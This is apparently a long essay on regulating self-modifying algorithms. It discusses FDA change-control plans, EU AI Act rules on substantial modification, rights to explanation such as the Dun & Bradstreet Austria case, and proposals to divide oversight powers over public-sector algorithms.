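The FDA calls a change manual if any step needs a person's input, review or decision, and automatic if software makes the change without human involvement. The maker must state which kind of change it proposes. Only automatic changes make a device self-modifying. If the maker tests and releases each version, the device is an ordinary trained model with a faster route to approval.

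The FDA says it will consider automatic changes, but it is cautious about them. It suggests that makers set limits on what the software may alter and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that an authorised plan does not give a maker blanket permission for autonomous learning.

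When changes are automatic, the protocol has to run automatically too. The software collects new cases, retrains the model, compares the result with the pass mark, and installs or discards it. An auditor with good records could reconstruct all this, but it's possible that nobody at FDA or the company ever saw the version used to treat a particular patient. If the software adapts to each hospital, two hospitals that bought the same device may soon be running different versions, and the auditor will need the records from the right hospital.

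It is unclear whether such an arrangement would satisfy the Conseil constitutionnel, which required the authority to control and validate an algorithm's changes. An authority could argue that it validated all the permitted versions at once. That argument is convincing if the versions differ only in an alarm threshold that may move between two known values, but much weaker if they include thousands of possible neural networks that nobody has tested.

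### One device and its second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imvaria used the plan to produce a second version.

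The first version used only the scan. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). The second version then combines the results of both models. If the extra information is missing, the first version handles the case alone. The FDA's guidance gives age as an example of an input that a plan might add.

Under the plan, the second version had to meet the original's statistical targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. The company also had to show that the second version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the first on either measure. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

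| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease correctly cleared (of 217) | 188 | 191 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require one. Allowing for chance, the second version's sensitivity might be 1.2 points worse than the first's, which is well within the margin. The new inputs did not improve detection in patients whose lungs still worked well, and both versions detected only 11.8% of the cases in that group.

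The procedure worked as intended. The company made one planned change and tested it against a margin fixed in advance. The evidence is less satisfying for an outsider. Imvaria staff co-wrote the paper, and the full architecture and training procedure are proprietary. The 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence about current patients. Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, but if a company reuses them for every update, its developers may gradually learn what suits those patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

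Few devices have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues, using FDA's databases, found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers could not identify why other makers don't use plans.

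### The European exception for systems that learn

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea far beyond medicine. It imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan in this category. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must put it through a conformity assessment.

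A later change can make that assessment outdated. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for the modified system. Under general EU guidance on product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

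Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the act's preamble, describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An algorithm that keeps learning is therefore lawful within a range that its provider has described and assessed.

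Article 15(4) also requires developers of these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations, and to take measures against any such feedback loop. The benefits agency with two districts had this problem. If the act covered its algorithm, the supplier would have had to deal with the loop before selling the algorithm, perhaps by discounting finds by the number of visits, as Ensign and colleagues propose. The phrase "as far as possible" leaves room for argument about how much correction is enough.

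The European exception is much less detailed than the American plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the range of permitted changes, and points to FDA's plan as the most developed model available. The two also differ in who does the checking. For hiring tools and most other high-risk uses outside regulated products, Article 43 has the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. "Approved in advance" may therefore mean that the company approved its own range of changes.

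### When an update makes a new hiring tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, uses the example of a hiring tool to show how hard it can be to apply these definitions. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Later, its human resources department also uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

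Schnurr then considers four smaller changes, where the answer is less clear.

| Change | Who makes it | What stays the same | Why it might be substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for all the retailer's jobs | Retailer | Functions and data | It affects a broader group of people |
| Retrain it on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | The kind of data | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
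| Adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Code and training data | The risks may shift |
| Replace the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | The tool's purpose | Accuracy changes significantly |

Retraining is the easiest of these to plan for. The vendor could state in its documentation that customers will retrain the tool once a year on applications of the same kind, and that nobody may use the new version if the gap in accuracy between men and women exceeds a set limit. A person starts the retraining, but that makes little difference because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes of any sort.

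The new weights are a harder case. The retailer sets them through the vendor's interface, so the vendor could say that it foresaw every setting the interface allows, but it may not have assessed their effects. For example, a retailer that gives more weight to unbroken employment may shortlist fewer mothers, even though nobody has touched the code or retrained anything.

Replacing the underlying model is technically the largest change, yet it could be the easiest to excuse. According to CERRE, whether a replacement is excused depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it or the exception for learning systems covers it. A vendor that wrote "we may update the underlying model" would presumably claim to have anticipated the replacement. Regulators should ask for more than that, such as a test that every replacement has to pass.

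The answer also affects who is accountable. Under Article 25, a retailer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties, but if the change is routine, the vendor remains the provider. When an applicant is rejected, the vendor could blame the retailer's weights and the retailer could blame the vendor's model, which is the problem of many hands again.

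### Rules that do not yet apply

In June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

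- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include hiring, education and credit scoring.
- From 2 August 2028, they also apply to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly gained time. She objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay should also worry people who want strict control, because no provider has yet had to defend the range of changes it chose.

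In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines meant to explain where routine updates end and substantial modifications begin. Schnurr recommended that month that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial. He also suggested checking periodically whether a series of small updates had added up to a substantial modification. FDA's comparison with the original device serves much the same purpose.

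### How wide may the range be?

Providers have a reason to define the range broadly, because a change outside it may require another assessment, while a change inside it requires little extra work. CERRE calls this a "strategic choice" for providers. Its paper generally favours leaving routine updates alone, but acknowledges that a permissive approach could leave the rules with little effect. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

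Suppose the benefits agency's plan sets a broad range, letting the algorithm divide 100 inspections between two districts in any way, as long as the number of fraud cases found does not fall. The algorithm moves from a 60–40 split to 80–20 and still finds five cases. The change is authorised, and the agency can truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that it followed the approved procedure. A narrower plan might let the algorithm move at most five inspections a month, and only towards the district with more cases per inspection. Both districts have a rate of 5%, so the algorithm would not move any.

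The second plan is better mainly because of its test. A limit of five inspections a month would slow the drift, but with the wrong test the algorithm would still reach 80–20 in four months. Whoever approves a plan should therefore spend at least as much time on the test as on the list of permitted changes. Even a good test of one system can miss how that system affects others that use its results. CERRE illustrates this with a chain of four hospital systems.

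The FDA is fairly well placed to resist a plan that is too broad. It can ask the maker for revisions and, if problems remain, refuse to authorise the device unless the maker withdraws the plan. If the provider of a European hiring tool assesses itself, no outside body does this before the tool goes on sale. National authorities can step in later, but by then the tool will already have ranked applicants.

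### Monitoring instead of approval

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic and colleagues argue that regulators should put continuous monitoring ahead of approving updates. Locking an algorithm does not make it safe, because the world around it changes. A hospital may buy new scanners or begin to treat older patients, and a model that nobody has altered may then make more mistakes. Approving changes in advance will not reveal this, because the model has not changed.

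This is a strong objection to a regulator that approves a plan and then doesn't monitor the results. FDA has moved some way towards accepting it. Its guidance expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they update their devices, and *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance on detecting data drift once a device is in use. But Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the work FDA has yet to produce.

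Monitoring works only if someone eventually finds out what the right answer was. The Fibresolve study had surgical tissue for 94.7% of its patients, but in ordinary practice doctors use the device before deciding on invasive tests, so they will often have no tissue to check it against. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The benefits agency learns about fraud only where it sends an inspector, so its monthly figures would confirm that district A produces more cases. Inspecting some claims chosen at random would give the agency a better check, but it would have to arrange this before the algorithm started reassigning inspectors.

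Somebody must also decide how bad the figures may get before the system stops. If nobody sets that limit beforehand, the decision will fall to the people who bought the system and have reasons to keep it running. Babic and colleagues are right that approving updates cannot replace monitoring, but monitoring works better with a threshold approved in advance.

### Who takes part in the approval?

An elected Congress gave FDA the power to approve plans, and anyone may comment on the agency's guidance at any time. But these comments concern general rules. For a particular device, the maker proposes the changes, the tests and the pass marks, and FDA's staff accept them or ask for revisions. The agency encourages makers to discuss a plan with it before they apply, but its guidance gives patients no part in these discussions. Afterwards the public can read a summary, from which the maker may withhold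 trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

This matters more because the choices are not purely technical. FDA's guidance leaves the figures blank in its example of the intensive care monitor. Suppose the original version detects 90% of patients who become unstable, and the plan allows that rate to fall by up to three percentage points. Among 1,000 such patients, the new version could miss 30 more in return for fewer false alarms. That may be a good trade-off, since nurses who hear false alarms all day may start to ignore real ones. But patients and their families might choose a different limit, and a company that competes on having a quiet monitor has its own interest in reducing false alarms.

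Approval in advance gives a court or a parliament a standard for judging later conduct, though in Bovens's terms it is not yet accountability. The FDA can ask a company why it released a version that missed the agreed margin. A parliament can less easily ask why the margin was three points rather than one if only the agency and the company knew about the choice.

The AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, so the public can find out that many of these systems exist. But when a provider assesses its own system, no official has to approve the range of permitted changes before they affect people. This gives the public only weak control, especially over software that a public authority uses to make decisions about citizens.

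An authority buying such software could do better by publishing the contract's permitted changes, tests and stopping rule in draft and inviting comments from the people affected before signing. Suppliers would object that this exposed trade secrets, and a fraud unit could reasonably keep some thresholds private, but neither objection would justify withholding the margin of error the authority was prepared to accept. Even from a fully published plan, a rejected applicant would learn only how the software was allowed to change, not why it had rejected her.

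## The view that those governed are owed an explanation

Applicants rejected by software usually ask why, and some political philosophers think the authority has a duty to answer. In 2025 the EU's highest court found such a duty in data protection law. The philosophers disagree about who is owed the answer and what it should contain.

### From power to explanation

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, derives the duty from what makes power acceptable in a democracy. His argument has four premises:

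1. Algorithmic systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones.
2. People may hold power over others only if they use it within proper limits and have a right to it. Using it well is not enough.
3. Neither condition is met unless members of the community can find out whether it is met.
4. They can find out only if those in power can explain how they decide.

Anyone who exercises power through an algorithm must therefore be able to explain it to the community. Lazar allows that an extremely valuable goal may sometimes override this duty.

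He uses "power" to mean the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. One of his examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that informs American decisions on whether to detain people before trial. In the past, anyone who wanted to influence bail decisions in dozens of places at once had to go through a legislature or the courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could do it by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

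Anyone who thinks good results are enough will object to the second premise. Lazar replies that even well-used power restricts people's freedom and places some people above others. Public rules and a way of challenging decisions restore some equality, because they give citizens power over the powerful. Authorisation, usually through democratic processes, also restores some equality, because those in power then act with the permission of the people they govern.

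The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Lazar defends with an example. A town appoints 1,000 residents as litter constables, but a computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish that he did not drop. Even if she is a constable, she has no way to prove it, and it is hard to see why he should obey her, so the town has failed to give her authority.

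Lazar also compares authorisation with consent, which people must give knowingly and can withdraw. The comparison suggests that self-modifying algorithms are a bigger problem than fixed ones. If a parliament approved a benefits algorithm in January and cannot find out how the algorithm has changed by June, it does not know whether to withdraw its approval.

Lazar illustrates the fourth premise with Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it had classed as overpaid. It emerged during a class action that the algorithm averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Nobody could have objected to the rule without knowing about it.

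Still, people trust the brakes on a bus because an inspector has certified them, and perhaps an auditor could certify an algorithm in the same way. Lazar's position leaves some room for this. He asks that authorities be able to explain their systems if called upon, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow, not that they explain every decision to everybody. Where openness would help cheats or enemies, they may explain in private to the public's representatives. The duty then looks much like Bovens's account to a forum.

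Some critics conclude that it is unreasonable to demand explanations of algorithmic decisions, because human officials often cannot say what really motivated their decisions either. Lazar answers that an official can say what evidence she used, which procedure she followed and who authorised her to decide, without analysing her private motives. An authority can give the same information about a program.

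### Three things to explain

People who demand an explanation may want to know why the authority made a particular decision, how its system works in general, or why it adopted a system with these aims. The benefits agency that divides its inspections between two districts would face all three questions from different people.

| What needs explaining | Question for the agency | Who most needs the answer |
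|---|---|---|
| A particular decision | Why did an inspector visit my flat? | The claimant and whoever hears her complaint |
| How the system works | How does the algorithm divide the visits? | Auditors, judges and regulators |
| Why the agency adopted it | Why try to find as many cases as possible, and at whose expense? | Parliament and the public |

A good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered. A claimant in district A who is told that inspectors found more fraud there still does not know that the algorithm does not account for the number of visits. An auditor who corrects that mistake might never ask whether catching five cheats a month justifies sending inspectors to 95 honest people. Ministers should have to answer that question because it is political.

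Lazar thinks authorities owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. European law has so far focused on the individual instead.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A woman in Austria, known in the court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

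The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued in court that trade secrecy protected the rest. It lost in 2019. When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the City Council of Vienna refused on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. The score it disclosed showed that she had very good credit, even though she had been turned down as a credit risk for payments of €10 a month.

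A Vienna court now had to decide exactly what the agency must disclose, and it appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. An agency whose algorithm revised itself every week could not supply such a list, because each rule would last only a week.

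The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the EU, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must enable them to understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to do this. Companies must meet this standard even when their systems are complicated.

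The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

The right exists so that people can use other rights. Someone who does not know why a system rejected her can hardly contest the decision or put her side of the case. The words "actually applied" matter for the same reason, since a plausible account of how the system usually works would lead her to contest the wrong thing. If CK's real profile differed from the score the agency had shown her, the agency had to explain the difference. For a self-modifying algorithm, the explanation would have to describe the version that decided her case, and whether anyone can produce a truthful one is a question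 of evidence.

The court held that EU law does not permit a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must instead show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This stops companies from judging their own secrecy claims, but in some cases a judge will understand the decision better than the person it affects. France's 2018 rule for public authorities is stricter, because an authority that cannot disclose how its algorithm works may not decide by algorithm alone.

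### Which decisions the law covers

CK's right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which guarantees it at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers. Article 22 gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

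As with the French rule, an organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the result. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, including those that an employee signs. It applies to most uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the organisation that used the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

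Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. A household that loses power because an algorithm rerouted the supply cannot use Article 86 to find out why. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants the court's reasoning to apply to the AI Act. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes guidelines under which people would first request an explanation and then, if it suggested a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority. An organisation that declined to explain would have to promptly say why. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help the many people who do not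 know that an algorithm was involved.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended act, marks no change to it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments do not alter the dates of provisions they do not address. However, the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the high-risk rules, including the provisions that define the systems in Annex III. The right in Article 86 depends on that definition, so it is doubtful whether anyone can make much use of it before December 2027.

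People may have to wait even longer for explanations from government. The amended act gives providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, if the systems were in use before the new start date. Other systems on the market before that date are exempt from the act unless their design later changes significantly. A lender whose old algorithm keeps modifying itself may one day have to show that none of the changes were significant to remain exempt.

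The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council appears to have dropped the change. The bill had not completed the legislative process by July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

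### Explanations that create dependence

Even if every organisation obeyed these rules, citizens might gain little control over the algorithms used to judge them. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the two most prominent ways of explaining an algorithm, counterfactuals and transparency, make people dependent on the state and on experts respectively.

Someone given a counterfactual explanation learns what to change to get a better result. This gives her more power over her future, as Pamuk accepts. But she does not learn how the system decides or whether it is any good, so she has to take the advice on trust. She could usually reach the threshold for a better result in several ways, and whoever chooses which one to mention gains some power over how she lives.

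Pamuk imagines a child protection algorithm that advises parents on how to keep their child, for example by giving up alcohol or moving to another home. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

A caseworker might give the same advice, but Pamuk points out that parents can argue with a caseworker and are more likely to find the caseworker's reasons understandable. She adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice come to fit its patterns, which makes the algorithm more accurate and harder to reform. If the algorithm also learns from its results, the advice and the predictions could reinforce each other, rather like the police patrols in Ensign and colleagues' simulation.

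Her most striking example is the "Catch and Revoke" policy, which the US State Department announced in March 2025. Officials used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and they reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. A counterfactual explanation might show a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases. That would teach other students what not to write without showing anyone whether the policy was justified.

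Transparency, in Pamuk's sense, means disclosing how the model works, such as its design, its parameters and the weight it gave to each input. Such disclosures give most people both too much information and too little, and officials often cannot interpret them either. The public and officials then rely on specialists, who may work for the company that built the system. Those specialists can decide what to simplify and leave out, and voters cannot remove them.

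Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been very open about its child welfare screening tool, but experts still disagree about whether the tool is fair. It gives a risk score to children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. The county published much of its data and methods, paid for outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and one critic argued that it discriminates against the poor. Pamuk complains that the county never defended its choices in a forum accessible to the affected families.

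Pamuk fairly criticizes counterfactuals because a person can use one to win her own case without changing the system, but this criticism is easy to overstate. CK would have been much better off with a correct counterfactual than with a statement that her credit was very good.

### Justifying the system in public

Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification". The officials who bought and use a system would have to explain in public what it is for, why it has one target instead of another, how its makers trained it, and who gains and loses from it. They would defend these choices by appealing to values such as fairness or freedom, and could do so in a partisan way, as politicians do with a budget. The public would judge the defence through parliamentary scrutiny, public hearings, the press and protest.

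For the visa policy, officials would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the tool, and whether it treated people from different countries differently. They would also have to say how many innocent students they were prepared to expel to catch one real sympathiser, and the public could understand all of this without knowing how a neural network works.

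Her best evidence comes from Britain in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled the A-level exams that decide university places. The government used an algorithm to assign grades, based on each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of its pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, which let people connect the unfair results with the choices behind them. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts.

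The A-level case may make Pamuk's proposal look stronger than it is, because every student knew roughly what grade to expect, so the victims could see that something had gone wrong before anyone explained it. An honest claimant in district A has no expected result to compare with, and would not know that inspectors were visiting her neighbours four times as often as people in district B. The A-level algorithm was also a fixed formula that the government used once, and Pamuk notes that it did not involve machine learning.

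Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not unlawfully discriminate, so she thinks it would have met his standards. That seems a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants the value judgements inside a system put on the public record so that citizens can object to them. But Pamuk is clearer that a lawful, properly authorised system can still be a bad policy, and that voters are entitled to reject it for that reason.

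Her proposal suits self-modifying algorithms surprisingly well. The rule behind a decision may change every night, but the target stays the same unless somebody changes it or lets the program do so. Officials can therefore defend the target even when they can't keep up with the rules. They have to keep defending it, because the same target may burden different people next year. The benefits agency would need to publish how many honest claimants it had visited in each district each month, and answer for the trend.

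The proposal still needs experts. If Allegheny County publicly defended its aims, somebody would still have to work out whether the tool met them. The researchers might go on disagreeing, but citizens would at least know what the disagreement was about.

Private suppliers are another obstacle. The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* notes that the US Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency controls, which often excludes software it only licenses. A survey of federal agencies found that nearly half of 157 uses of AI came from commercial suppliers or partnerships with them. The essay warns that an individual right to explanation can suit these companies well, because they can explain one decision to one person without disclosing anything the wider public could use.

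### Results instead of reasons

A patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons will probably take the more effective one. Lazar attributes this argument to the philosopher Alex John London, and many people would extend it to government. If careful tests show that an opaque algorithm makes fewer mistakes, insisting on an explanation means accepting more mistakes for the sake of a principle.

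The argument has force. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. An opaque system gets 95% of them right, leaving 500 people with a wrong decision, while a system that staff can explain gets 90% right and leaves 1,000. If explanations help people overturn half of the explainable system's wrong decisions, and nobody can overturn any of the opaque system's, each system leaves 500 wrong decisions in place. But overturning half would be hard, since many people never appeal. On these invented figures, an agency that cared only about the number of mistakes would often do better with the opaque system.

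Lazar first replies that the argument would also justify rule by a wise and kindly dictator, even though his subjects would still have good reason to overthrow him. The comparison is stronger against a whole government run by inscrutable machines than against one benefits algorithm that a parliament has authorised and can withdraw.

His more useful reply is that medicine can tolerate opacity because researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Public algorithms often meet none of these conditions. Claimants and fraud inspectors do not want the same thing. There may be no correct answer to test against, or the algorithm's own decisions may shape the results, as they did in the benefits agency's two districts.

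An authority can sometimes create better conditions for testing, as the benefits agency could with random inspections. Where such tests are possible, Lazar's reply is somewhat weaker, and an authority has a better case for using a model that nobody fully understands.

Pamuk could accept much of this. Some legal scholars, including Coglianese and Lehr, hold that administrative law does not require an intuitive link between an algorithm's inputs and outputs. Pamuk does not insist on such a link either, provided that officials can justify the system as a whole. Good test results would be part of that justification, but they would not give grounds for an appeal to a person whom the system had wrongly refused.

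But somebody has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can test for it. The agency's 60–40 and 80–20 splits are equally good at finding cases, but 80–20 spreads visits to honest people much less evenly. No trial can determine which measure to use, so the minister has to defend one in public. If the public finds the defence unconvincing, it also needs a way to make the minister change the target. Pamuk acknowledges that her proposal works only where citizens have effective ways to sanction officials.

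## The view that power over the algorithm must be divided

Citizens have little hope of sanctioning officials who control the evidence against them and also rule on complaints. A benefits agency could easily end up in that position by setting its inspection algorithm's goal, running the algorithm, approving each new version and answering claimants who object. Supporters of checks and balances want to split these powers among bodies that can overrule one another.

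Constitutions usually give the powers to make rules, apply them and judge disputes to different bodies, so that nobody can excuse their own mistakes. A self-modifying algorithm makes a rule and applies it in the same operation. The French senators objected to this in 2018, and it is also a reason to give the agency that runs the algorithm as few of the remaining powers as possible.

### Who should hold which power

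*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that fails to divide this power. The city buys one platform to coordinate its traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budget. After some early successes, officials let the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Police patrols and recorded incidents reinforce each other, as in Ensign and colleagues' simulation. Nothing has malfunctioned, but no official can fully explain how the platform traded one goal against another. Residents complain to the politicians they elected, although the important choices were made when the platform was designed and authorised.

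Santoro wants several bodies to set limits before such a system runs. Legislatures and regulators would set prohibitions and require due process and transparency. City leaders and agencies would turn these into policies for particular uses. Before winning a contract, suppliers would have to show how they implement the limits. The limits would cover what the system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when it must pause.

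He says little about who hears complaints or checks old records. For the benefits agency, a fuller division might look like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim and the limits | Legislature | Who gains and who loses under each possible aim |
| Run the algorithm | Agency | Which version is running and what it is doing this month |
| Approve changes | Separate regulator | Test results for new versions, and the pass marks |
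| Check the records | Auditor answering to parliament | Past versions, their inputs and their outputs |
| Judge complaints | Court or tribunal | The rule applied to this claimant, and whether the law allowed it |
| Halt the algorithm | Body outside the agency | A few live figures, and what will replace the algorithm |

Few of these bodies need to understand a neural network. The legislature needs to know how many honest claimants receive a visit in each district, a figure any member can understand. The auditor needs the most detail but can take months to study it. The body that can halt the algorithm needs a little information immediately. The regulator's role is the least familiar in government. The FDA fills it for medical devices, but most agencies that decide about benefits or policing have no equivalent regulator.

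### Permission before use

Laws on government algorithms often allow an agency to use one as long as a person oversees its decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents of this kind. He concludes that people cannot reliably oversee these decisions, and that the requirement lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to a judge or caseworker. He would require an agency to get permission before using an algorithm.

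The agency must first write a report that justifies its plan and shows that the use does not cross a "red line". Some scholars and communities would say that facial recognition and predictive policing cross such a line, however accurate they became. The agency must then consider how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if tests show it to be accurate and fair, the agency can measure the outcome it predicts, and outsiders can examine its code and training data. The agency needs better evidence when the stakes are higher.

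If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm may make most of the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. Green wants this research done before adoption, with experiments on laypeople and then on the officials who will use the system. Afterwards the agency should keep monitoring the system's use, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

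The agency must then publish its report and obtain approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. For local governments, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must send the council a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes comments and justifies the final version in light of them. Courts often check whether the agency really responded to the comments.

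The benefits agency would probably fail before it reached a council. It learns about fraud only where it sends inspectors, so it cannot show that its measure of risk is valid. Green would also confine machine learning to pure prediction problems, and choosing how to spread inspections is not one, because it requires weighing the fraud caught against the intrusion on honest people.

Green's framework fits a self-modifying algorithm less well. It assumes that "algorithms make decisions according to predetermined rules", and experiments with officials in June provide little evidence about the rule the algorithm will use in December. Notice and comment applies when an agency modifies a regulation, but no agency can consult the public every night about an algorithm's changes. Instead, the public would have to approve the algorithm's aim and the range of permitted changes, preferably for a fixed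 period. The agency would then have to seek approval again when that period ended, and the algorithm would stop if the council took no action.

Council approval also has weaknesses. The department writes the report the council relies on, and most councils have few staff who could challenge it. A council that has approved a system also shares the embarrassment when the system fails. Green concedes that robust public participation in such decisions "remains an open challenge". Even so, his proposal would improve the debate after a failure, because people would ask agency leaders why they adopted the algorithm instead of asking a caseworker why she didn't override it.

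### Procedure written into software

Legislatures also control agencies by setting the procedures they must follow. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators continually inspect what agencies do, from "fire alarms", which let citizens complain when an agency harms them. Both work after an agency has acted, but a law that makes an agency gather evidence and give reasons can steer its decisions beforehand, without anybody watching them. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made that argument in 1987, and a privacy engineer at Google, the son of one of the three, has applied it to software.

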